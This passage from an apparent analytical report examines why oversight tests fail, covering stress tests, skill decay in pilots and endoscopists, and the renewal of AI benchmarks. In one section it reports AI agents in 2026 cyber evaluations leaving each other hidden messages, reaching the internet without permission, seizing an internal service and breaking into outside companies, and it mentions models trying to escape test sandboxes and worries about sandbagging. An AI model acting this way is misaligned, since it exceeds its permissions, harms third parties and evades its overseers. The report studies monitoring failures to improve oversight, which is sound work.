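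But the tests are weak evidence for that explanation. They had no comparison group that encountered threats more often, and the investigators may have known which weaknesses to exploit. The equipment or procedures could also have caused the failures. Covert tests can show that a checkpoint fails, but airports need other evidence, such as recordings of what the screeners looked at, to find out why.

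### The stress test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

An institution can also keep using a test that everyone passes after the test has stopped working. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are companies that buy or guarantee US home loans. A 1992 law created a regulator for them, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, and required it to check each quarter whether they had enough capital to survive ten years of severe conditions. The stress test took effect in 2002, and both companies reported more than enough capital in all 24 quarters to mid-2008. In September 2008, the government took them over as insolvent. They eventually received $187.5 billion from the US Treasury.

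Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, found that OFHEO had never re-estimated its model of mortgage defaults. The model relied on loans made between 1979 and 1997, although lending practices had since changed. During the crisis, borrowers defaulted four to five times as often as the model predicted. Frame and colleagues recalculated the stress test for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. The legal minimum capital for guaranteed loans was 0.45% of their value.

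| Model of defaults | Estimated losses first exceed 0.45% | Estimated losses at the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original model | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% |
| Same model, re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.7% |
| Re-estimated, with more information on borrowers and local conditions | Second quarter of 2007 | 3.7% |

Regularly re-estimating the old model would have given a warning three quarters earlier, and a better model would have given one five quarters earlier. Frame and colleagues chose the better model's additional information after the crisis, which may exaggerate how well that model would have performed, but the benefit of re-estimating the old one does not depend on that choice.

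The scenario was also too mild. It assumed that house prices would rise slightly for ten quarters and then fall by 11% from their peak, but they fell by 18%. Frame and colleagues are more critical of the ten quarters of rising prices, because new loans are especially likely to default in their first few years. They don't regard the smaller fall as a flaw in itself, since a test severe enough to prevent every failure could cost more than it was worth.

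Even an updated test would have left out many loans, because it covered only those that the companies already held or guaranteed. More than half of their loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test in 2005 could not have counted them, however good its model of defaults was.

Frame and colleagues give reasons other than complacency for why OFHEO didn't revise the model. The law required a test that outsiders could reproduce, so OFHEO published every equation, and any change meant a new round of public consultation. The companies were also politically powerful, and Congress controlled OFHEO's budget. These obstacles could have prevented a revision even if OFHEO saw the need for one. Two dozen passes in a row may also have made a revision seem less urgent, but this is speculation.

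Publishing the model also turned the test into a compliance exercise and would have allowed the companies to take risks that the model measured badly, much as an AI developer can optimise for a fixed benchmark. Comparing the model's predictions with actual defaults could have revealed that it was out of date, but the passes could not, because they depended on those same predictions.

### Oversight of AI tests in 2026

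OpenAI staff had seen several warning signs before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in separate runs had begun leaving each other messages on an improvised message board in May. Late that month, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed that some agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cyber evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it.

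On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of a shared internal service. The responders took the service offline, rebuilt it and restricted access, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. The incident response leaders still did not realise that the message board existed or why it mattered.

Hugging Face detected the break-in before OpenAI did. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had contained an attack by an AI agent, but it didn't know whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert on 19 July, and by 20 July its staff had connected the two events.

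Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI puts it more mildly, accepting that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

These facts do not show that the staff checked too little because earlier tests had gone well. They investigated the June alert, and the failure was in the decision that followed. Other problems were organisational. One team's observations did not reach the people who needed them, and OpenAI had focused its monitoring of models' written reasoning on internal coding rather than on research runs like these. To judge the June decision by Moray and Inagaki's standard, we would need to know what the on-call staff knew at the time, how often similar alerts had been harmless, and what would have been lost by stopping the run.

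For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying how the models had behaved. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, writes that OpenAI set the period in scope as 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the warnings in May and June. The investigation was not designed to establish what OpenAI's staff knew and decided, and for now the public account of that comes mainly from OpenAI. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations with much deeper access, including interviews with staff.

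Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for longer. The three break-ins it disclosed in July happened during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that Anthropic began its review on 23 July, after learning of OpenAI's disclosure. It stopped all cyber evaluations that day and had identified the three incidents by the next. Anthropic says these evaluations ran without the monitoring it normally uses to prevent misuse. On 27 July, it told the three organisations and Irregular, the evaluation company that was its partner in the tests.

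The speed of the review shows that the evidence was fairly easy to find once Anthropic looked for it. But Anthropic had just learned what to look for from OpenAI's disclosure, so the speed is weaker evidence that it should have found the incidents in April. The incidents were also extremely rare. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures of six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Cancers in breast screening are roughly 80 times as common. At five minutes per transcript, one person would need almost six working years to read them all, and the experiments on rare targets suggest that such a reader would miss some. Automated searches avoid the problem of boredom, but they can still miss incidents, and Anthropic's scan missed a fourth one.

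OpenAI now expects responders to pause any activity that triggers a severe alert from its monitors if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This will interrupt some harmless runs, but it is worthwhile if break-ins do enough damage. If a break-in does 500 times as much damage as an unnecessary pause, for example, responders should pause whenever the probability of a break-in is above about 0.2%.

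OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying this incident, so it might not work as well on an unfamiliar one. The company is adding tripwires and automated probes that regularly test its controls, much as airports test screeners with planted images. These can show whether the monitoring raises an alert, but it did raise one in June, so OpenAI would also need to send its on-call staff realistic test alerts and record whether they stop the run.

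## Skill decay after long disuse

If on-call staff respond badly to a realistic test alert, they may not have looked at it carefully, or they may no longer know how to investigate it because their skills have decayed. Skill decay is a particular risk for people who seldom use their training. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, give the example of military reservists, who may train once or twice a year and then have to perform at short notice.

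Showing decay requires a test at the end of training as well as one years later. An analyst who now finds half the faults planted in a model may once have found 80% of them, or may never have found more than half. To separate decay from complacency, testers can tell the analyst that the model contains a fault and ask them to find it. An analyst who had merely stopped checking should then do well, but one who has forgotten how to search will still struggle.

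### How researchers measure decay

In the standard experiment, researchers train people until they reach a set criterion, such as one attempt without errors, and record how well they perform. The participants then go without practice for days or months before the researchers test them again. The loss is usually expressed in standard deviations:

d = (average score after the gap − average score after training) / standard deviation

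A d of −1 means that the average person now does about as well as someone at the 16th percentile of the group did right after training.

Researchers can also measure how quickly people relearn the skill. If someone first needed 20 attempts to reach the criterion but only eight after the gap, the earlier training saved 60% of the attempts. People can therefore fail an unexpected test and still relearn the skill much faster than a beginner would learn it. Fast relearning helps little when the first attempt matters most, as it does for a pilot whose instrument has failed.

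Relearning during the second test can also make decay look smaller than it was. If researchers average ten attempts, for example, people may recover part of the skill along the way. Studies also differ in how much they train people before the period of disuse. Arthur and colleagues found that some studies defined "mastery" as one error-free attempt and others as three. People keep improving after their first perfect attempt, so participants in different studies began the period of disuse with different amounts of skill.

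### What the meta-analyses found

Arthur and colleagues reviewed 270 articles and could use about a fifth of them. After removing 11 outliers, they had 178 independent results from 8,719 participants.

| Time without practice | Results | Average change, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | About 0 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
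| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

The table shows large losses, but it doesn't reliably show how loss changes with time. People do not regain a skill by waiting three months, so the smaller loss at 29 to 90 days must come from differences between the studies or from chance. Half the results come from gaps of a week or less, and only 14 from gaps of more than six months. The analysis is therefore good evidence that unused skills decay, but it provides little evidence about how much skill remains after a year.

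Arthur and colleagues also misread one of their own figures. In their summary, they report a loss of 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year (1.27 in their detailed results) and interpret it as performance at "less than 92%" of the earlier level. A loss of 1.4 means that the average participant did worse than about 92% of the group had done straight after training. The size of the loss in points depends on how much scores vary. On a 100-point test, it would be 7 points if the standard deviation were 5 points, and 28 if it were 20.

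Skill at cognitive tasks, such as problem solving and decision making, decayed more than skill at physical ones, with average losses of 1.15 and 0.75. The average loss was 1.00 when researchers scored accuracy and 0.32 when they scored speed. The largest difference was between people who took the second test under the same conditions as the first (0.94) and people who took it under different conditions (2.07), but the 2.07 figure is based on only four results.

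Arthur and colleagues had expected skill at tasks with a fixed sequence of steps, such as preflight checks, to decay faster than skill at continuous tasks, such as tracking a target. They found the opposite, with losses of 0.71 for fixed-sequence tasks and 1.04 for continuous ones. They suspect this is an artefact, because their continuous tasks were mostly cognitive and scored on accuracy. Another meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found more decay in fixed-sequence tasks. Both meta-analyses found more decay with longer gaps and heavier cognitive demands.

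*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger analysis, gives better estimates of the rate. It combines 1,344 results from 457 reports and treats the length of the gap as a continuous quantity. Losses grew by 0.08 standard deviations a month when researchers scored accuracy and by 0.06 when they scored speed or a mixture. On average, people lost half of their training gains after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 11 for mixed measures and 13 for speed. These figures cover only procedural skills that involve movement, so they may be a poor guide to purely mental work.

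### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Airline pilots fly regularly, but automation does much of the flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged about 17,800 flying hours, in a full flight simulator. All 16 said they had trained thoroughly in flying from basic instruments, but only two still practised it even occasionally.

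The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well. During the arrival, each of the 16 pilots was assigned three courses, three speeds and three altitudes, for a total of 48 of each. Flying by hand from basic instruments, they strayed from one course, seven speeds and five altitudes. With the autopilot on, they strayed from no courses, four speeds and one altitude. The difference was not statistically significant, but a moderate difference could easily go undetected with only 16 pilots. Speed control was less reliable when pilots had to break off a landing and climb away. In one of the two hand-flying conditions, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds.

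The pilots did worse when they had to keep track of the flight themselves. Casner and colleagues took away the computer that normally follows the route and asked them to navigate by radio beacon, which none of them still practised. Only one of the 16 made no significant errors. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly and 15 reached it, but more of them made errors later, when they had to work out where they were and what came next. Four did not set the final course printed on their chart, seven misjudged the point for breaking off the landing, and three descended below the permitted altitude.

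The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings. All 16 pilots noticed something was wrong when an altimeter lagged, but five did not compare it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their altitude. When a heading indicator failed, only nine pilots diagnosed the problem. Noticing a fault and working out what it means seem to be separate skills.

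Casner and colleagues inferred the decay, because they had not tested these pilots earlier in their careers. Some pilots may never have been good at diagnosing failures, and the navigation tasks may have been harder than the hand-flying ones. But an older experiment with a proper baseline found a similar pattern. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. They could still control the aircraft well, but their memory for procedures had deteriorated significantly.

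Staying mentally involved may protect these skills. An experimenter asked the 2014 pilots roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose thoughts strayed from the flight more often made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. With 16 pilots, the true correlation could be between about 0.1 and 0.8. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following what the automation does lose the skill of doing it themselves. But a pilot whose mind wanders during the test may also make mistakes without having forgotten anything.

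### Endoscopists and AI assistance

In medicine, the best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting growths in late 2021. Whether the system was on depended on the date of the examination. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

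In colonoscopies performed without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before their centres introduced AI assistance and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The fall of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

This was an observational study, however, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed capacity for patients from the waiting list. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have differed in ways the records don't show. Busier doctors may also have searched less thoroughly, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent looking. The fall was about as large after they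 adjusted for patients' sex and whether they were over 60, but they could not adjust for differences nobody recorded. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also lists seasonal variation and longer-term trends as possible explanations.

The fall was also uneven. Among the five female endoscopists, the detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the total decline. Among the 14 men, it dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that chance could explain. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones, as a reason detection rates fell furthest at the best centres. It can explain that pattern, but it can explain the overall fall only if the whole group had an unusually good autumn.

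Even if AI caused the decline, lack of practice is a doubtful explanation. The endoscopists still did nearly half of their examinations without AI, and the study covered only a few months. Doctors with decades of experience would be unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma under those conditions. They may instead have searched less actively because they had come to expect help, the explanation Budzyń and colleagues also favour. That would be closer to complacency than to skill decay, and a reminder to search carefully might reverse it.

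The result matters for evaluations of AI whichever mechanism explains it. After the AI system was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% without, so the system seems to have helped. But the assisted rate was still lower than the 28.4% found before the introduction. If AI weakens doctors' unassisted work, a trial that compares assisted and unassisted examinations side by side will exaggerate the benefit. A change in patients could equally have lowered both later rates.

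Later evidence has not confirmed the effect. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer Through AI-Enhanced Liquid Biopsy, Endoscopy*, a review, calls the studies inconsistent and cites a prospective trial in which endoscopists' unassisted skills neither improved nor declined. A trial needs about 820 examinations in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, so a smaller trial that finds no decline would be weak evidence against the Polish result. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a prospective trial, describes evidence on long-term effects as scarce.

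### Why rare interventions demand the most skill

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why people who supervise automated systems often get little practice in the skills they most need. Automation handles the ordinary cases, so people take over mainly when something has gone wrong. They must then understand an unusual situation, often quickly, which takes more skill than routine operation. The more reliable the automation is, the less practice they get, so Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training people.

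Bainbridge also warned that the first people to supervise an automated process can rely on skills they learned by running it themselves, but their successors will not have that experience. An organisation can therefore appear safe for years after it automates a task and become vulnerable only when its older staff retire. Newer staff would lack the skills rather than have lost them, so a refresher course would do little for them.

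Simulators help, but instructors can simulate only the faults they know about. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching general strategies rather than responses to particular faults. Casner and colleagues' results fit this advice. Pilots who sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better when the instruments failed, perhaps because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures.

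### When an organisation forgets

Groups can lose skills even when no individual forgets anything. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that weapons designers depend heavily on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and cannot fully write down. Computer programs did not capture everything that happens in an explosion, so designers had to judge which predictions to trust. They learned that judgment by working with experienced colleagues and seeing their designs tested. If design and testing stopped for long enough, MacKenzie and Spinardi argued, later designers would have to partly reinvent the weapons.

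They cite the Soviet bomb project as evidence. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, yet they did not test a copy until 1949. The delay alone does not show how much tacit knowledge mattered, because they also had to produce the plutonium, which takes years however good the instructions are. The interviews with designers are more direct evidence, although designers had an interest in stressing how hard their expertise would be to replace.

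The United States carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992. Since then, its laboratories have relied on more detailed computer simulations, experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction, and regular inspections of stored weapons. They have recorded interviews with retired designers, and the two design laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, review each other's work. Younger designers can also try to reproduce the results of old tests, which gives them some feedback, but mostly on designs whose results are already known. This exercise cannot fully check their judgement about an aged or altered weapon. The two laboratories may also make the same mistake, because they rely on the same old data.

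Records and experienced staff can both fail to preserve a skill. In the 2000s, the United States needed to make Fogbank, a classified material, again to refurbish a warhead. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process from the 1980s and that almost all the staff who knew it had left. Engineers rebuilt the process, but the product was not right. They eventually found that the original material had depended on an impurity in its ingredients, which modern purification removed. The original workers had not known this, so interviewing them would not have solved the problem. Making small batches throughout the gap probably would have revealed the problem much sooner.

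### Practice that slows decay

Researchers know more about initial training than about when to schedule refreshers. Donovan and Radosevich (1999), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Distribution of Practice Effect*, combined 63 studies that compared practice spread over time with practice in one block. The average person who spaced their practice performed 0.46 standard deviations better, ahead of about 68% of those who practiced in one block. This supports spreading a course over several sessions, but it does not show how often someone who finished the course two years ago should return.

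Overlearning, which means practising beyond the first error-free performance, probably helps too. Arthur and colleagues describe an experiment in which soldiers who overlearned how to disassemble and reassemble a machine gun lost less of the skill. Their meta-analysis found little effect, but only 30 of the 178 results included information on overlearning, and the amounts varied little.

With a half-life of about 6.5 months for accuracy, people would lose roughly a quarter of their gains in just over three months if they lost the skill at a steady rate. An annual refresher would therefore leave them well below their trained level for most of the year. Casner and colleagues note that aviation rules already allow longer gaps for some skills than for others. Pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly by sight without passengers, but only six months if they want to fly on instruments,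 which is mentally harder.

### What carries over to AI evaluators

Pilots, endoscopists and laboratory volunteers do quite different work from people who test AI models. The finding most likely to apply to AI testing is that skill at mental tasks judged on accuracy decays more than skill at physical or speed-based tasks. Finding a flaw in a long transcript, or working out why a monitor raised an alert, is mental work in which accuracy matters most. The exact rates of decay do not apply, because the 2025 meta-analysis covers skills that involve movement, and Arthur and colleagues did not focus on perceptual skills, such as spotting an odd line in a transcript.

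The comparison also assumes that evaluators once had the skill and then stopped using it. A red-teamer who breaks weaker models every week is still practising, even if the newest model resists every attack. The risk of decay is greater for someone who has a program run the attacks and only reads its reports. Skills can also go out of date. An attack that worked on 2024 models may fail in 2026 however much the tester practises it.

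A laboratory could measure skill decay among its evaluators by having them search for planted faults in one set of models right after the evaluators are trained, and in an equally hard set six months later, with no refresher in between. It should score first attempts separately, so that relearning does not hide the loss. If 20 evaluators searched for ten faults each and their detection rate fell from 80% to 60%, the drop would be more than four times its standard error, assuming the searches were independent. A second group that kept practising would show whether the later set was harder. The laboratory could also tell half the evaluators in each group that the models contained faults, since a drop that disappears after the warning suggests complacency.

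## How test suites are renewed and retired

Even experienced evaluators need tests that the newest models can fail. A test stops being useful when models can solve its hardest tasks, or when its answers leak into their training data. Most ways of renewing a test fix only one of these problems.

### Harder successors

When a test becomes too easy, its makers can write a harder one. The ARC Prize Foundation has done so twice with ARC-AGI, which tests how well a system works out unfamiliar rules. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version in 2019. Each of its puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles stayed hard for five years. In December 2024, ARC Prize reported that a preview of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with much more computing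 power.

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same format but harder rules, and the leading models at first scored in single digits. ARC Prize had checked that at least two people could solve each puzzle within two attempts. This mattered because a low score alone could mean that the test was either difficult or broken. By February 2026, the best score was 84.6%.

The foundation changed the task for ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026. A model enters an unfamiliar game without instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends partly on how many actions it needs compared with people. The best model at release scored about 0.5%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that on 3 September Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% on another harness, which had features OpenAI designed for managing the model's working context.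 ARC Prize compares models by their scores on the standard harness, which still leaves room to measure progress, whereas Astra's score on the other harness leaves almost none.

The leading models' scores started low again with each new version, partly because designers look for tasks that current models can't do. A successor may also measure something new, as ARC-AGI-3 does.

Maintainers can also keep the old tasks and add harder ones. The tasks behind METR's original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which narrowed the confidence intervals for recent models. Fourteen weeks later, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Extending a suite preserves more continuity than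 replacing it, but it helps only until the new tasks also become too easy for models.

### Questions replaced on a schedule

New questions protect a test against leaked answers. LiveCodeBench collects programming problems from contest websites and records when each one appeared, so testers can use only problems published after a model's training data ends. When Jain and colleagues introduced the benchmark in 2024, they found that one DeepSeek model did much worse on problems published after its release, probably because it had seen some of the earlier ones. LiveBench takes questions from recent mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles, and its makers planned to replace the whole set about every six months.

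New questions are not necessarily harder. Akhtar and colleagues rated saturation as very high for LiveBench and high for LiveCodeBench, even though both regularly add questions. Difficulty can also vary from month to month, so models can be compared fairly only on the same questions. Testers also need to know when a model's training data ends, and they usually have to rely on what the developer tells them.

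### Questions written against current models

On Dynabench, a platform that Kiela and colleagues introduced in 2021, people try to write questions that a current model gets wrong, and they see the model's answer immediately. If the model fails, other people check that the question has a clear answer before adding it to the test. When a better model arrives, the writers start again with that model. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that such updating makes it harder for developers to optimise for the test, but this is a qualitative observation rather than a measured effect.

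In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021), Bowman and Dahl argue that building tests adversarially, from examples chosen to make models fail, ensures that current models do badly but obscures the abilities the tests are supposed to measure.

Choosing questions that a model fails also selects faulty ones, as happened with Humanity's Last Exam, and this gets worse as models improve. If, for example, 3% of the questions people write are faulty and the model fails all of those, they make up a larger share of the chosen questions as the model answers more of the sound ones correctly.

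| Sound questions that the model fails | Faulty share of the questions it fails |
|---|---|
| 30% | 9% |
| 10% | 24% |
| 2% | 61% |

In the last case, 13% of the questions in the final test would still be faulty even if the checkers caught nine out of ten bad questions. A test aimed at one model's weak points is also unfair to that model in a comparison with others.

### Unsolved and unpublished problems

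If nobody has solved a problem, its solution can't be in a model's training data. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős uses problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, who left hundreds of them open.

The first ten questions in First Proof, which eleven mathematicians began in February 2026, came from the mathematicians' own research. They had solved the questions but not published the solutions, which they kept encrypted for about a week while others tried the questions. We therefore know that people can solve these questions, whereas an open problem may be too hard for anyone to solve.

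Claimed solutions to open problems need careful checking. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, but the model had found existing solutions in the literature that the website listing the problems had missed. New proofs take even more work to check. OpenAI at first thought six of its ten First Proof answers were probably correct, but changed its mind about one after mathematicians examined it.

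Testers can also use each problem only once, because later models may have read the solution. They can compare models fairly by giving them the same new batch at the same time, but the next batch may be easier or harder. Open problems are therefore most useful for showing that a model can do something new. They can't rule out a capability, because a model that solves none of them may still be able to do everything an ordinary specialist can.

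### Contests and tasks without a top score

A head-to-head contest has no fixed ceiling because each model's opponents improve too. On Chatbot Arena, users see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one, and the site converts the votes into ratings. If model A's rating is D points above model B's, the expected share of votes for A is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 points corresponds to 64% of the votes, whether both models are weak or both are strong.

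The ratings depend on the voters' judgement, however, and someone who can't tell which of two proofs is correct may vote for the one that reads better. Developers can also exploit chance by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models on the site before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good, the best result would typically have been about two standard errors too high. Even an accurate rating only compares models, so it can't show whether any of them could carry out a particular cyber attack.

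METR has tried using a fixed task with an open-ended result. One trial used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes since May 2024. METR had six AI models try to improve on a record from March 2026, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run, and compared their gains with what people achieve for the same money. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI model and a person achieve the same improvement. The model is better value on smaller budgets, and the person is better value on larger ones.

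The estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 improved the record by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. The measure can detect small differences, but only with careful checks. It also requires an estimate of human costs, and METR considers that estimate very uncertain. Interviews with two contributors and an estimate by Opus 4.6 both suggested about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. That cost may rise as the record approaches what the hardware allows, so METR would have to keep re-estimating it.

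METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that measured how much models help people. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

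Testers can repeat this comparison with each new model, using an older model as the baseline. But every round needs new participants, because people who have already done the task know which ideas work. A speed-up on one script is also weak evidence about research as a whole.

### Tests written by AI

Test suites would be faster and cheaper to renew if models could write good tests. METR's November 2026 update included a trial in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers scored them. Newsroom America reports two results that seem to conflict. It says that METR employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

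Both can be true if the bar means competent work and usefulness is a stricter standard. A design could be clear and feasible but measure something METR already measures well or has no reason to measure. Newsroom America does not explain where METR set the bar, so this is only the most likely interpretation. Either way, people should not yet leave the design of evaluations to models. The improvement over the past year suggests this may change, although METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish.

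Models are much better at writing questions once people have decided what to measure. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues used language models to generate 154 sets of questions about models' behaviour, though people still mostly decided which behaviours to test. Human reviewers agreed with 90% to 100% of the answer labels.

AI-written tests also need a reliable source of answers. A model can't be trusted to mark questions that are too hard for it, but it can sometimes construct a problem from a known answer, for example by adding a bug to working software. The model that writes the test and the model that takes it may still share blind spots, especially if one company trained both. A developer worried about sandbagging has even less reason to let a model write its own dangerous-capability tests.

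### The cyber tests of mid-2026

In cybersecurity, testers can quickly need several of these methods at once. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* describes earlier benchmarks as collections of isolated tasks, such as staged hacking puzzles or vulnerabilities that developers had already fixed. In late June 2026, the testing company Irregular released a benchmark that covers more of a real attack, including whether models can run their own code on a remote machine, gain higher privileges and reach a restricted network. Wiz, a security company, and Vals AI, which evaluates models, have been developing tests of similar operations.

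David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that public cyber benchmarks were "totally saturated" by the last quarter of 2025. His company's agents had beaten all of them within four weeks, with additional training and help from human experts. Armadin sells automated red-teaming, so it benefits from the view that ordinary tests are inadequate. The result doesn't show that an unmodified model would beat the benchmarks. But real attackers can also train models and add expertise, so a developer that wants to rule out a dangerous capability should take the result seriously.

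Slater wants new tests to measure how much a long attack costs as well as whether it succeeds. Cost would remain informative after success became routine, because more people can afford a $100 attack than a $100,000 one. He also warns that models try to escape the isolated environments used for testing. More realistic cyber tests therefore need stronger containment, which makes the tests more expensive.

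Other testers have changed what they count as a failure. Anthropic said in July that it was working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a standard jailbreak benchmark that would measure what an attacker achieves as well as whether a jailbreak is possible. The US government gave its agencies until 1 August to establish a classified process for testing the capabilities of advanced models. Classification would make leaks less likely but would also prevent outsiders from finding faulty tasks, as they did in Humanity's Last Exam.

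### How long tests last and what they cost

Some tests now become much less useful within a year of release. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 in September, and that Epoch then declared the tier saturated.

| Test | Early best score | Later best score | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, and later its 500-problem subset MATH-500 | 6.9% in 2021 (full set) | 99.2% in 2025 (subset) | About 4 years |
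| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% in July 2025 | 97.6% in September 2026 | About 14 months |
| SWE-bench Pro | 23.3% | 80.3% | 8 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 0.5% in March 2026 | 62.7% in September 2026 | Under 6 months |

The table shows how fast scores rose rather than complete lifespans, since some tests, such as ARC-AGI-3 on the standard harness, can still separate models. The rise on Tier 4 is also partly due to Epoch correcting the faulty problems. Even so, the figures fit the warning from Stanford's AI Index, quoted by Axios, that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months."

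A test is most informative when models score in the middle of its range, but Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that models improve so quickly that they spend little time there. On the success curve, the rise from 5% to 97.6% amounts to about 6.6 units of ability. If ability had risen steadily over the 14 months this took, the best models would have spent only about eight of those months solving between 12% and 88% of the problems.

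Building a test can take about as long. Lawrence Chan estimates that having two experts complete each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours. That is eight weeks of full-time work for ten specialists, even if they all succeed on the first attempt. Other people would first have to write and check the tasks. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed for the speedrun, the specialists' time would cost $480,000, so Chan's figure of more than a million dollars implies higher pay or large additional costs. In 2024, many academics were shocked that GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, had cost about $100,000.

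*You're gonna need a bigger boat* argues that METR had the money to add more long tasks and should have done so sooner. In the January suite, Opus 4.6 solved 98% of the 82 tasks that take people under four minutes. It also solved 94% of those that take between 16 minutes and about an hour, so the shorter tasks added almost nothing to the estimate of its time horizon. The criticism is statistically sound, and METR did release longer tasks in November.

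Even a well-funded suite takes time to build, and models improve in the meantime. If horizons double every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues estimate, they will be about three times as long after the six months that a new suite might take. Its designers should therefore include tasks about three times as long as they would choose for today's models. They should also include some easier tasks, because a suite that every current model fails can't be used to compare those models.

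### When to retire a test

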